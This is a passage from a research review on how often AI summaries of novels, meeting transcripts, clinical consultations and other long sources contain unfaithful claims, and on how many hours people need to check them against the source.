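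The best F1 score with the entire book was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for quotations, but the two scores came from different models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.13 higher with the entire book than with quotations, and Claude 3 Opus scored another 0.20 higher with the entire book. Kim and colleagues did not test Claude 3 Opus with the quotations, so its score with them is unknown.

With only quotations as evidence, GPT-4 Turbo rejected about half of all the claims, so it caught most of the unfaithful ones but also rejected hundreds that were faithful. About 15% of its rejections were right, only slightly better than the 10% it would have got by rejecting claims at random. With the entire book, it accepted most of the faithful claims but also well over half of the unfaithful ones. Which failure is worse depends on what is done after the check. If a person rechecks every rejected claim, false alarms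 take up that person's time, while missed errors reach the reader.

The quotations were also poor evidence for anyone who hadn't read the source. They were typically only 150 to 250 tokens long, and they often contained "he" or "she" where the claim had a name. The annotators had chosen them to support verdicts they had already reached from memory. The experiment therefore shows that a few lines out of context are not enough to check a claim, at least for GPT-4 Turbo, but it leaves open whether a well-chosen chapter would be enough.

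### True and false claims in pairs

Karpinska and colleagues' NoCha test gives a cleaner comparison because it includes results for one model given different amounts of text. Readers of 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. A model is given the book and judges each claim separately. It scores only if it gets both right, so guessing yields 25%.

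An example on the NoCha website shows why the test pairs true claims with false ones. In the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*, a character called Nusis studies a "reagents key" found in a wooden chest. The true claim is that she can't work out which type of portal it opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the object is actually a cure for poisoning. One model rejected the true claim on the grounds that the key wasn't found in the chest. It correctly rejected the false claim without raising that objection, so a test that used only the false claim would have given it full credit.

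People who had read the same books judged 152 of the claims and matched the intended answer on 97%. The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, got 56% of its pairs right. Across the six commercial models, accuracy was 60% when one or two sentences were enough to judge the claims, 48% when it took one longer passage, and 42% when it took the whole book. The 60% figure is rough because it is based on only 15 pairs.

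Karpinska and colleagues also gave GPT-4o only the 5, 25 or 50 excerpts that BM25 ranked highest, each about 285 words long. Fifty excerpts made up 17% of a book on average.

| Text given to GPT-4o | Both claims right | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 29% | 34% | 90% |
| 25 excerpts | 46% | 58% | 82% |
| 50 excerpts | 51% | 66% | 80% |
| Entire book | 58% | 78% | 76% |

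The pair scores cover about 350 pairs that every set-up attempted. The other two columns cover all the pairs each set-up could handle, so GPT-4o's figures there leave out the longest books, which did not fit in its context window.

The pattern matches the one in *FABLES*. When the model received little text, it rejected most claims, whether true or false, and it accepted more of the true ones as it received more text. Here the model stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the added text. This result is better evidence than the *FABLES* scores are that giving a checker little text leads it to reject true claims.

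Irrelevant text can also make some models less accurate. Four of the books were short story collections, so the researchers could give a model either the one story relevant to a claim or the entire collection. With the entire collection, Claude 3 Opus lost up to 44.5 percentage points of accuracy, and GPT-4o and two other models lost less. The Gemini models held up fairly well.

Models' explanations could be wrong even when their verdicts were correct. Three of the researchers read the explanations that models gave for correct verdicts on seven books the researchers knew. The share of explanations containing errors ranged from 17% for Claude 3 Opus to 66% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. For example, GPT-4o rightly rejected a claim about who helped to dispose of a body, but supported its verdict with a quotation that does not appear in the novel, in which one character grabs another by the neck.

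By February 2025 the top NoCha score had risen to 67.4%, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025, *CLIPPER*). That model is also obsolete now, so its score is a poor guide to current models. *LongNovel* has since tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, on summaries of long stretches of novels.

Pham and colleagues wanted to train small models for the same task, which takes thousands of claims. When they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write claims straight from a whole book, 29% of the claims in a sample had explanations that cited the wrong chapters. They got better results by having models first condense each book into chapter outlines about a tenth of its length, then write claims from the outlines. Training on these claims raised one small model's accuracy from 28% to 76% on new claims of the same sort, but only from 17% to 32% on NoCha.

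The researchers think the gap arises because human readers write claims about details that the outlines leave out. If so, a test built from outlines will make a checker look better than it is. Their explanation also suggests that chapter outlines and the intermediate summaries made during merging are of limited use for checking a summary, because they can't show whether claims about omitted details are true.

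### Errors in stories of a few pages

Length is only part of the difficulty. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested AI summaries of stories under 10,000 tokens, short enough for GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to process whole. Nine experienced writers supplied 25 stories that had never appeared online, then judged the summaries of their own stories. They rated 44% of GPT-4's summaries entirely faithful, 30% of Claude 2.1's and 8% of those by Llama 2, a smaller model that had to merge partial summaries of the longer stories. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 did about as well on the longer stories as on the short ones.

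Many of the errors came from meaning that a writer implied but didn't state. In one story, "The cold settled into me" is meant to show that the narrator dies on a mountain top, but according to the summary, the narrator decides to stay there. Unreliable narrators also led to errors. One narrator claims to want a small, normal life, then meets a woman who loves travelling and decides she is just like him. GPT-4 reported that the two share a desire for a simple life. A checker could find a line in the story to support each half of that claim, but the narrator's unreliability, which a reader picks up from the story as a whole, undermines it. All three models scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators, though there were only ten of them.

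Seven of the writers also marked individual errors, marking 104 unsupported interpretations and 104 errors of faithfulness in total. However, writers know what they meant, and may mark down a summary for missing something that few readers would have found in the text. If the source is only the text, and not what the writer intended, these scores may be somewhat harsh.

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024, *STORYSUMM*) studied how many errors human checkers miss even when the source is short. They used 96 AI summaries of amateur stories. The stories averaged 767 words, or about two pages. Three freelance annotators labelled every sentence of every summary, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.85, and by their labels 63.5% of the summaries were faithful.

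Three of the researchers then judged the same summaries and resolved each disagreement by discussion. Next, GPT-4 proposed possible errors, and new annotators accepted or rejected them. This round found many real errors, but the annotators tended to believe the model and accepted some false ones too, so the researchers reviewed the results before using them. After they merged all three sets of labels, only 37.5% of the summaries counted as faithful. The original annotators had found 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. They had agreed closely because they applied the same standard, but also partly because they missed the same errors.

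The errors that every method caught were mostly about central events, while those that some methods missed tended to be small details or twists of meaning. One story opens with a narrator hoping for a valentine, and the summary described him as someone who dreams of finding love. By the end it is clear that he has lured a woman to his home to kill her and eat her heart. A checker who stopped at the opening lines, which appear to support the summary, would have missed the error.

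This makes the faithful rates in *FABLES* look too high. In nearly every case, a single reader judged, partly from memory, claims about a book more than a hundred times as long as these stories. Readers' 97% score on NoCha does not show that they would have caught every error, because those claims came one at a time and their writers had made each one clearly true or false. An error in a fluent summary is probably harder to notice, so some claims that *FABLES* counts as faithful may be errors the reader missed.

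## How often summaries of transcripts, reports and articles are unfaithful

In *FABLES*, 69% to 91% of claims in summaries of novels were faithful, depending on the model. At work, people are more likely to want a summary of a meeting, a medical consultation or a set of submissions. Published error figures for such summaries range from under 1% to over 90%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and how strictly they judged it.

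### Meetings and interviews

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) uses transcripts of 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council discussions, each 800 to 1,200 words long. A model proposed three topics for each transcript, and five models each wrote a short summary on every topic. Professional linguists judged all 3,966 summary sentences, counting a sentence as faithful if the transcript stated or implied it. On the main topics, 4.4% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's sentences were unfaithful for meetings and 8.8% for interviews, compared with 14% to 29% for the four open models.

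All five models are obsolete, but one finding may still hold. When the transcript barely mentioned the requested topic, the average rate of unfaithful sentences rose from 14.4% to 27.8% for meetings and from 17.5% to 27.8% for interviews. Most of the models added information from outside the transcript. GPT-3.5 Turbo did this much less, and occasionally wrote that the document did not discuss the topic. If parking came up only once in a council meeting, a summary of what was said about it is probably riskier than a summary of the main business.

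Some of the errors are typical of summaries of speech. Models reported as fact one speaker's opinion that airlines had "forfeited" the right to regulate themselves, and described a ruling that could let students graduate as one that already had. In another summary, a model added up three carmakers' planned job cuts and got 300,000 instead of 100,000.

*I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) had four chatbots summarise transcripts and minutes of local-government meetings in about 200 words and in about 500. It ran each prompt five times and compared the results with summaries that people had spent three to four hours writing. The short AI summaries contained almost no invented content, and all except those by Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human ones. ChatGPT-4o invented or got wrong less than 1% of facts. The long AI summaries contained more invented content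 and only about half of the facts in the human versions.

### Medical consultations

An AI scribe drafts the clinical note of a consultation for a clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were British with actors as patients, 45 were American, and the researchers wrote the other 40 themselves.

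Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute each of these against the full transcript, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 reported errors, or roughly 265 distinct ones, because separate searches often found the same error. They appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%.

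Some of the errors were inventions that a later doctor could easily take for fact. After telephone consultations, two of the products recorded what patients had said as findings from a physical examination. In one call, the clinician had explained that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash as if someone had examined it. Another note used "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, as the name of a patient whose real name was inaudible. A third recorded that a thumb splint had been applied, although the clinician had suggested one and immediately changed to a wrist brace.

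The 31.3% includes errors that don't make a note unfaithful, since 23.1% of the surviving errors were omissions and some others were text in the wrong place. The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for one set of invented consultations. None of the products had access to a patient record, which could have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

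Two clinicians checked samples of the reported errors without knowing which ones the models had rejected. They judged 32 of the 33 surviving errors to be genuine, but also all 13 of the rejected ones. Either the models rejected many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept any error they are shown. These samples don't show which, because the clinicians accepted nearly every item.

### Inquiry submissions and public consultations

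Early in 2024 Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, had Amazon Web Services test whether Meta's Llama 2 70B model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Five ASIC employees scored AI and human summaries without being told that a model had written some of them. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024), the human summaries received 61 of 75 points and the AI summaries 35. The test covered only five submissions, as Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* notes, and the testers spent only a week improving the model's set-up and prompts.

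The points measured quality, and a summary could lose them for vagueness without containing an unfaithful claim, so they can't be converted into an error rate. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* gives the AI summaries 10 points out of 15 for coherence, against 12 for the human ones, but only 5 for finding recommendations on conflicts of interest. ASIC's chair told senators that the AI's work "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", though Amazon's draft report said some of the summaries contained misleading information. That report, which Riotact (2024) quotes, also warned that AI summaries could create more work because someone would have to check their facts.

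Newer public-sector projects mostly concern public consultations, where officials may have to read large numbers of responses. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post by the British housing ministry, reports that a tool called PlanAI cut the time needed to analyse responses on planning from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes in an English pilot. This doesn't show that the summaries were faithful, because an unfaithful tool could be just as fast. The ministry's earlier post, MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), describes planning officers reviewing the summaries before anyone relies on them more widely. In a government project listed in OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), people still read and checked every response. That is the safest arrangement, but staff read as much as before, so any time saved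 has to come from sorting and drafting.

### Articles, laws and other sources

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Four automatic methods split each summary into claims, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the source supported them. The table gives the average of the four scores, each of which is roughly the share of claims supported.

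| Source | Human-written summaries | The five models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 84% | 77–79% |
| Research papers, summarised as news | 69% | 72–75% |
| Sets of news articles | 82% | 74–76% |
| Recorded research talks | 80% | 72–75% |
| EU laws | 85% | 78–80% |

The checker probably rejects a fair number of faithful claims. It found no support in the source for 15% of the claims in the EU's official summaries of its own laws, which seems implausibly high, and for between a fifth and just over a quarter of the models' claims. The gap between human writers and models is therefore more informative than either score, and it was about six percentage points in four of the five collections. GPT-5.4 was also judging its own summaries, although they scored less than a point higher than the next model's in the collections where they came first.

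Human writers scored lower than the models only on research papers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to true background information that the writers added for lay readers. The human scores on research papers recovered when the checking methods could also use evidence from the web. The BBC journalists in the study by Maynez and colleagues also lost marks for adding true background information.

Liu and colleagues also had people rate the summaries on a five-point scale, with three raters for each source. The raters found the human summaries more faithful than any model's. Because the models might have seen these published summaries in training, the researchers had people write 120 new ones. With the new summaries, the human advantage in faithfulness grew slightly, to between 0.32 and 0.45 points.

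In the last test, each of the five models wrote an abstract of the paper itself, in 100 to 200 words. The researchers found eight errors, with at least one in every abstract. Claude's abstract gave the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven, Gemini's got the name of a checking method wrong, and GPT's named Claude as the model closest to the human writers when it was GPT. Few readers would suspect any of these errors without checking the paper.

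### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Study | Summaries | Who judged | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo on council meetings, main topics | Linguists | Unfaithful sentences | 4.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | The same summaries | Linguists | Summaries with an unfaithful sentence | 10.9% |
| CJR | ChatGPT-4o on council meetings | A research team | Facts invented or wrong | under 1% |
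| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes on consultations | Models, with samples checked by clinicians | Notes with an error or omission | 31.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 on EU laws | GPT-5.4 | Claims without support | about 20% |

The rates in this table depend partly on whether they count sentences or whole summaries, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo is more faithful than Claude Opus 4.6. The first two rows describe the same summaries, but the rate more than doubles when the unit changes from a sentence to a summary. Changing the unit can also reverse a ranking. On the main topics of council meetings, the open model WizardLM-13B had a lower rate of unfaithful sentences than the smaller WizardLM-7B (15.8% against 21.3%) but a higher rate of summaries with at least one (41.3% against 35.6%).

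Longer summaries are more likely to contain at least one error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If errors fell independently, a note of 25 such sentences would have a 31% chance of containing at least one. This matches the rate for the three scribes only by coincidence, since the two studies counted errors very differently, but it shows that the same notes can have a low error rate per sentence and a high one per note.

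How strictly errors are judged affects the measured rate at least as much. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge the same 1,295 possible errors in 115 of their notes under two instructions. When told to reject an error if there was any defensible case for doing so, it confirmed errors in 27.8% of the notes. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor, it confirmed errors in 96.5%. GPT-5.5 confirmed errors in 54.8% under the strict instruction. Fox and colleagues also cite a company's study in which the flagged rate on one set of notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported. Whether to count such inferences is the same choice as whether to accept claims that a source only "heavily implies".

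A rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how human writers would do on the same test. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one. More than half of the discrepancies in the British notes were missing facts, many of which a clinician might leave out on purpose. The 100% failure rate therefore reflects what the test counts as a discrepancy more than how well clinicians write notes.

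### Errors by position in the source

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested whether a summary's faithfulness depends on where in the source its material comes from, which could help a reader with time to check only part of a summary decide where to look. Six models, including GPT-4o, summarised sources made up of separate parts, usually five, such as the sections of a research article or several news stories about one event. A small automatic checker called MiniCheck scored each summary sentence against every part of the source, and the researchers assigned the sentence to the part that supported it best. This avoided penalising a part because the summary said little about it.

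In four of the six collections, summary sentences about the middle of the source were less well supported than those about its beginning or end. In the largest collection, where each source had 100 documents (about 88,000 words), GPT-4o and Claude also did worse on the middle, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on it.

The middle of a research article is also a different kind of text from its introduction and conclusion, and may be harder to summarise. To separate the effect of position from that of content, Wan and colleagues reordered the parts and had GPT-4o summarise them again. They judged each part's importance by its similarity to a reference summary, and placed the most important parts first, in the middle or last. The table gives the faithfulness scores out of 100.

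| Source | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific articles | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical articles | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| Sets of news stories | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Sets of scientific abstracts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle position gave the lowest score in only two of the five collections, and it gave the highest for both kinds of article. Wan and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to the middle position, but their measure of sensitivity includes rises as well as falls. The biggest effect was in the sets of 100 documents, where moving the important documents from the beginning to the end raised the score by 21.9 points. In the researchers' tests, MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of only 63% against human labels, so differences of a point or two mean little. The U shape is therefore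 a poor reason to skip checking claims about the beginning or end of a source.

Hierarchical merging and incremental updating both produced less faithful summaries than a plain request for a summary in every collection where the researchers tried them. Incremental updating also left some summaries with little about the middle of the document, because the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to replace it with material from the newest part.

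### Errors by position in the summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, examined how faithfulness varies with position in the summary. They had several small models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, both in 100 to 200 words and at up to 30% of the article's length. They divided each summary into five equal parts, broke the sentences into single facts and scored each fact with MiniCheck.

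For every model except Qwen 2.5, the last fifth of the long summaries was the least faithful, scoring about five points below the average of the other four fifths. Human judges found a much larger drop in the long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the eight article lengths, they accepted 91% of the facts in the first fifth, 88%, 85% and 84% in the next three, and 70% in the last. Shorter summaries also became less faithful towards the end, but the drop was smaller.

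In a comparison on news articles, human-written summaries became less faithful in the middle and then recovered, while Llama's kept getting worse. This suggests that the decline doesn't happen just because every summary ends with its least important and least careful material. Yang and colleagues suggest that as a model writes, it relies more on its own earlier sentences and less on the source. They credit Qwen's better result to sliding-window attention, which limits the model to a fixed span of preceding text. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 also uses a sliding window and still did worst at the end.

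This pattern is hard to reconcile with the U shape. Liu and colleagues found that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers do, so the end of a summary should often cover the end of the source, and Wan and colleagues found that models handle that part well. However, the summaries differed in length, and most of Wan and colleagues' had only seven or eight sentences. Closing sentences may also generalise about the whole document, and a checker that compares a fact with one passage at a time will tend to reject such sentences. It still seems sensible to check the last few paragraphs of a long summary more carefully, mainly because the human judges also found the drop, although the evidence comes from small models that are now old.

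### Whether length itself raises the error rate

Comparing error rates for a 1,000-word council transcript and a set of 100 documents can't show the effect of length, because the two differ in many other ways. A well-controlled test would keep the facts and the summary length the same and change only the amount of surrounding text. Karpinska and colleagues came close to this with their story collections, but they tested how well models judge claims. Studies of how well models write summaries are less well controlled.

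Wan and colleagues had models summarise one part of a source, then the same part plus another, and so on. For scientific and medical articles, faithfulness fell as parts were added, then began to rise again. For sets of news stories, it rose steadily with most models. Each added part brought new content to summarise as well as more text, and the sources were at most a few thousand words long.

Yang and colleagues compared summaries of articles of the same kind but different lengths. Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries were 83.3% faithful for articles of 1,000 tokens and 86.8% for articles of 8,000, with no clear trend in between. The summaries grew along with the articles, so neither article length nor summary length seems to have made much difference to the overall rate, although the last parts of the longest summaries were especially unfaithful.

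Liu and colleagues divided research papers into three equal groups by length and found signs of an effect. Human-written summaries scored higher for faithfulness than AI summaries by 0.26 points on the five-point scale for the shortest papers, 0.35 for the middle group and 0.57 for the longest. However, the judges were language models, which may themselves have trouble with long papers, and longer papers may also be more complicated. This is the best of the three pieces of evidence that longer sources cause trouble for recent models, but it isn't strong.

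The length of the summary is easier to study, because researchers can request several lengths from one source. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini summarise a 6,000-token article in about 50, 200 and 800 words, faithfulness fell markedly towards the end of the longest version. CJR also found more invented content in 500-word summaries than in 200-word summaries of the same meetings. Some increase would occur even if each claim were no more likely to be unfaithful, because longer summaries make more claims. If 2% of claims are unfaithful, a summary with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one unfaithful claim, and a summary with 40 claims has a 55% chance.

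## How the cost of checking grows with the length of the source

A shorter summary has fewer claims to check, but the source in which a checker has to look for them stays the same length. With a long source, the looking can take more time than everything else. There is a short argument that a careful checker has to read the whole source, however short the summary is:

1. One passage can be enough to confirm a claim.
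2. To reject a claim as unsupported, a checker has to establish that no passage anywhere in the source supports it.
3. The checker doesn't know beforehand which claims are unsupported.
4. So a checker who wants to catch all of them has to be prepared to read the whole source.

If a summary mentions earlier failures at Marsh Lane, a checker reading from the start can stop at page 58 if the committee describes them there, but has to read to page 120 before rejecting the claim if the committee never does. Annotators working for Krishna and colleagues on summaries of short stories and medical articles likewise searched the source thoroughly before they felt able to mark a claim as incorrect.

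A checker who reads the source in order usually has to read most of it to confirm every claim, even when all the claims are faithful. If each of n claims has one supporting passage at a random point in the source, the last passage comes, on average, n ÷ (n + 1) of the way through. For a summary with 24 claims, that is 96%.

The argument applies only to someone who wants to catch every unsupported claim. A less demanding checker could search for ten minutes and then delete any claim they hadn't found support for, though this would remove some true claims too. One experiment found little loss from checking only part of the source. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 members of the public to judge AI answers to questions about three popular science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the answers were wrong. People who had the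 whole article took 46 seconds per correct judgement and were right 86% of the time. People who saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer took 33 seconds and were right 83% of the time, which was not a significant difference. The second group accepted fewer answers (65%, against 72% for the first), perhaps because they rejected some that the three paragraphs didn't fully cover. The articles were short, though, and three paragraphs would be a far smaller share of a novel.

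### Search, structure and memory

A keyword search covers all 120 pages of the flood report in a second, but it can rule out support for a claim only if every supporting passage would contain the word. That is reasonable to assume for an unusual name or a sum of money, but not for criticism of the contractor, whom the committee might call "the firm" or "those responsible for the works". Nearly all the annotators whom Krishna and colleagues questioned had used keyword searches. One found them useful for names but less so for emotions and words with synonyms. Almost all the annotators still thought they had to read the whole source first, and one had tried skimming before deciding that reading everything was easier.

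The structure of some documents limits where support for a claim can appear. If a committee puts all its recommendations in the final chapter of its report, a checker can reject an invented recommendation after reading only that chapter. Similarly, a checker can test claims about prescriptions against the list of current medicines in a patient's record. This works only if the writers kept to the structure. A doctor may, for example, have mentioned a change of dose only in a letter. Medical articles have a fairly fixed layout, but Krishna and colleagues' annotators still had trouble with passages describing other people's research.

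Software can also organize sources that have no order of their own. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, had 18 people answer ten questions about a summary of 60 documents. In every version, the software had already linked the summary's claims to evidence. With the documents in a plain list, people took 12.3 minutes and got 6.3 answers right on average. When the software positioned the documents by relevance and by the part of the summary they related to, people took 8.2 minutes and got 8.6 right. Only three of the ten questions were about whether the documents supported the summary, and the gains were clearest on the other seven, so the software mostly reduced the time spent finding relevant documents, which is a large part of checking a summary of many documents.

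Someone who already knows the source can often judge a claim without rereading it. Kim and colleagues relied on this in *FABLES*, telling their annotators that they should not need to reread the book for most claims. The source still has to be read beforehand, but people who have already read it can check a summary more quickly. An officer who helped write the flood report could check the summary in minutes, while the councillors who are meant to use the summary could not.

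One reading of the source can also be used to check many claims, so reading time does not multiply with the number of claims in the summary. One reading can serve several summaries too. In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) had their writers produce five summaries of each short story so that one reading would serve all five. Most people at work have one summary of each document, so they can't share a reading across summaries, but several people may rely on the same summary. If twenty councillors receive the flood summary, one officer can read the report and check the summary for all of them.

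With these shortcuts, a checker can use search and the document's structure to verify some kinds of claim without reading the whole source, mainly names, numbers and facts with a fixed place. The checker still has to read everything to verify claims about motives, themes and anything else the source might express in other words.

### The cost in hours

A simple model puts the reading and the judging together:

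> total time = (words in the source ÷ reading speed) + (number of claims × time per claim)

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. It found that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. The average is well below the 300 words a minute that textbooks often give. At 238 words a minute, a 5,200-word short story takes 22 minutes to read, and a 91,000-word novel, the average length in *FABLES*, takes 6 hours and 22 minutes.

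The time per claim was high in *FABLES*. Kim and colleagues paid an annotator $200 per book to judge five summaries, which took about 11 hours, with a standard deviation of over 6 hours. That works out at $40 and 2.2 hours per summary, or about 5.4 minutes per claim. The fee did not cover reading the book, which would have added about $116 at the same hourly rate.

Krishna and colleagues reported a much lower figure, a median of 41 seconds per claim, for annotators working with stories of about 5,200 words. The table applies both figures to a summary with 24 claims.

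| | Story, 5,200 words | Novel, 91,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source once | 22 min | 6 h 22 min |
| Judging 24 claims at 5.4 minutes each | 2 h 10 min | 2 h 10 min |
| **Total** | 2 h 32 min | 8 h 32 min |
| Judging 24 claims at 41 seconds each | 16 min | 16 min |
| **Total** | 38 min | 6 h 38 min |

With either figure, checking one summary of a novel takes longer than reading the novel. If the same person checks five summaries of the novel at the slower rate, the total is about 17.4 hours, or 3.5 hours per summary.

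The two times per claim are for different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that claims about novels are eight times as hard to judge. Krishna and colleagues' annotators only had to decide whether the source supported a clause. In *FABLES*, the annotators copied out quotations for all but 107 of the 3,158 claims, wrote reasons for about half of them, and commented on each summary as a whole. Some of the extra time probably came from the length of the books, since finding a quotation takes longer in 91,000 words than in 5,200. The model doesn't account for this because it treats the time per claim as fixed.

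At 5.4 minutes per claim, judging 24 claims takes as long as reading about 31,000 words. Most of the time goes to judging claims when the source is shorter than that, and to reading when it is longer. If judging the claims in the novel's summary took no time, the check would still take 6 hours and 22 minutes, only a quarter less than before.

The reading times may be too high or too low. Fiction is easier to read than non-fiction, and at Brysbaert's average of 260 words a minute for fiction, the novel takes 5 hours and 50 minutes. But people who read for work may go more slowly. Wu and colleagues paid annotators to read whole books, which took them over 12 hours per book on average. If those books were about 100,000 words long, like the ones used to train the model, that is roughly 140 words a minute, though the hours may include breaks. Skimming is faster but reduces understanding, and someone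 who has only skimmed a book has weak grounds for deciding that it never mentions something.

### Judging a book in small parts

Wu and colleagues faced this problem when they trained OpenAI's book-summarising model in 2021. They needed people to compare many pairs of summaries, and comparing summaries of a whole book would have required someone who had read it. Researchers call the general problem of getting useful human judgements on work that is too long or difficult for people to judge directly "scalable oversight". Wu and colleagues split the judging in the same way as the summarising.

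Software cut each book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens, or 450 words. An annotator read a section in about 2.5 minutes, then took about 1.5 minutes to decide which of two summaries of it was better. The annotator usually made three comparisons per section, so reading took about 0.8 minutes per comparison. At the next level, the annotator judged a merged summary against the ten to thirteen section summaries it came from, without going back to the book. Reading a whole book and writing a summary of it took more than 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

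This reduces the time each judgement takes. At four minutes per section, judging all 200 sections of a book would still take more than 13 hours, about as long as reading the book and writing a summary of it, and judging the higher levels would take more time still. The method was worthwhile for training because a model can learn from judgements on some sections and apply what it learns to others. Training on only the opening part of each book worked about as well as training on all levels. Someone who needs one particular summary to be right has to check every section, unless they accept a sample. They could divide the 200 sections among several people to finish sooner, but the total hours would be the same.

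Tracing one doubtful statement back to its section through the intermediate summaries takes far less reading. In a typical book from this project, it meant reading at most one set of summaries at each of three levels, then the section itself. That is about 5,200 words, or 22 minutes, if it is clear at each level which summary to follow. If the statement is missing from the summaries at some level, the model probably added it when summarizing that level. The book might still support the statement, though, and ruling that out requires checking the full text.

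When annotators judge a summary in parts, mistakes can still carry through the merging because each annotator treats the text in front of them as correct. An annotator at a higher level would mark the model down for leaving out an important false statement, and could reward it for repeating one. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let annotators consult the original text, but decided against it partly because the model could take in so little text at once.

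Other errors arise because the meaning of a section can depend on text outside it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. An annotator who saw the same passage could easily have agreed. A slow build-up of love or resentment can also disappear from the summary, since each sign of it is too minor to include when summarizing its section. The annotators at every level might then do their job well and still approve a final summary that misses a main theme of the book. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors.

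### Time spent checking at work

Whether checking uses up the time a summary saves depends on what the person would have done without it. A councillor who would otherwise have read the flood report saves no time by reading the summary and then checking it against the whole report. An officer whose job is to write the summary has to read the report either way, so AI saves the time spent writing but adds time spent judging claims. Wu and colleagues' annotators took over an hour to write a summary of a book they had read. Judging 24 claims in 16 minutes would still save much of that hour, but judging them with reasons and quotations, as in *FABLES*, would take twice as long as writing the summary.

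Most recent measurements come from medicine, where the sources are much shorter than books, and they support this picture reasonably well. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians took a median of 7 minutes and 8 seconds to read a simulated patient record, while GPT-4 summarised one in 16 seconds. A full check by someone who didn't know the patient would take up most of the time saved.

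Time savings in clinics have been smaller. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, 17 clinicians spent 3 minutes and 22 seconds per visit reviewing records before they had AI summaries, and 3 minutes and 4 seconds afterwards. Those who had spent the longest on review saved the most time, but unusually long times tend to shorten anyway, and there was no comparison group. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* found that summaries did not significantly reduce the time physicians took to complete questionnaires. Some physicians ignored the summaries altogether after noticing small inaccuracies. Even so, 87.5% of the physicians expected the tool to make them faster, so opinion surveys are a poor substitute for timing people. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*,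 clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found 45% of the summaries not thorough enough, and the tool did not clearly reduce their mental workload.

AI seems to save more time when it drafts a document that the clinician would otherwise have had to write. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* combined 17 studies that counted the time for reviewing and editing, and found a significant overall reduction. The results differed greatly between studies, and their pattern suggests that some less favourable ones may never have been published. Three of the individual studies show how much results can differ:

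- In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, the median time to write a discharge note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32.
- In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025, doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds sooner than those who wrote their own. That difference could have been chance. Referral letters took longer with the AI draft than without it.
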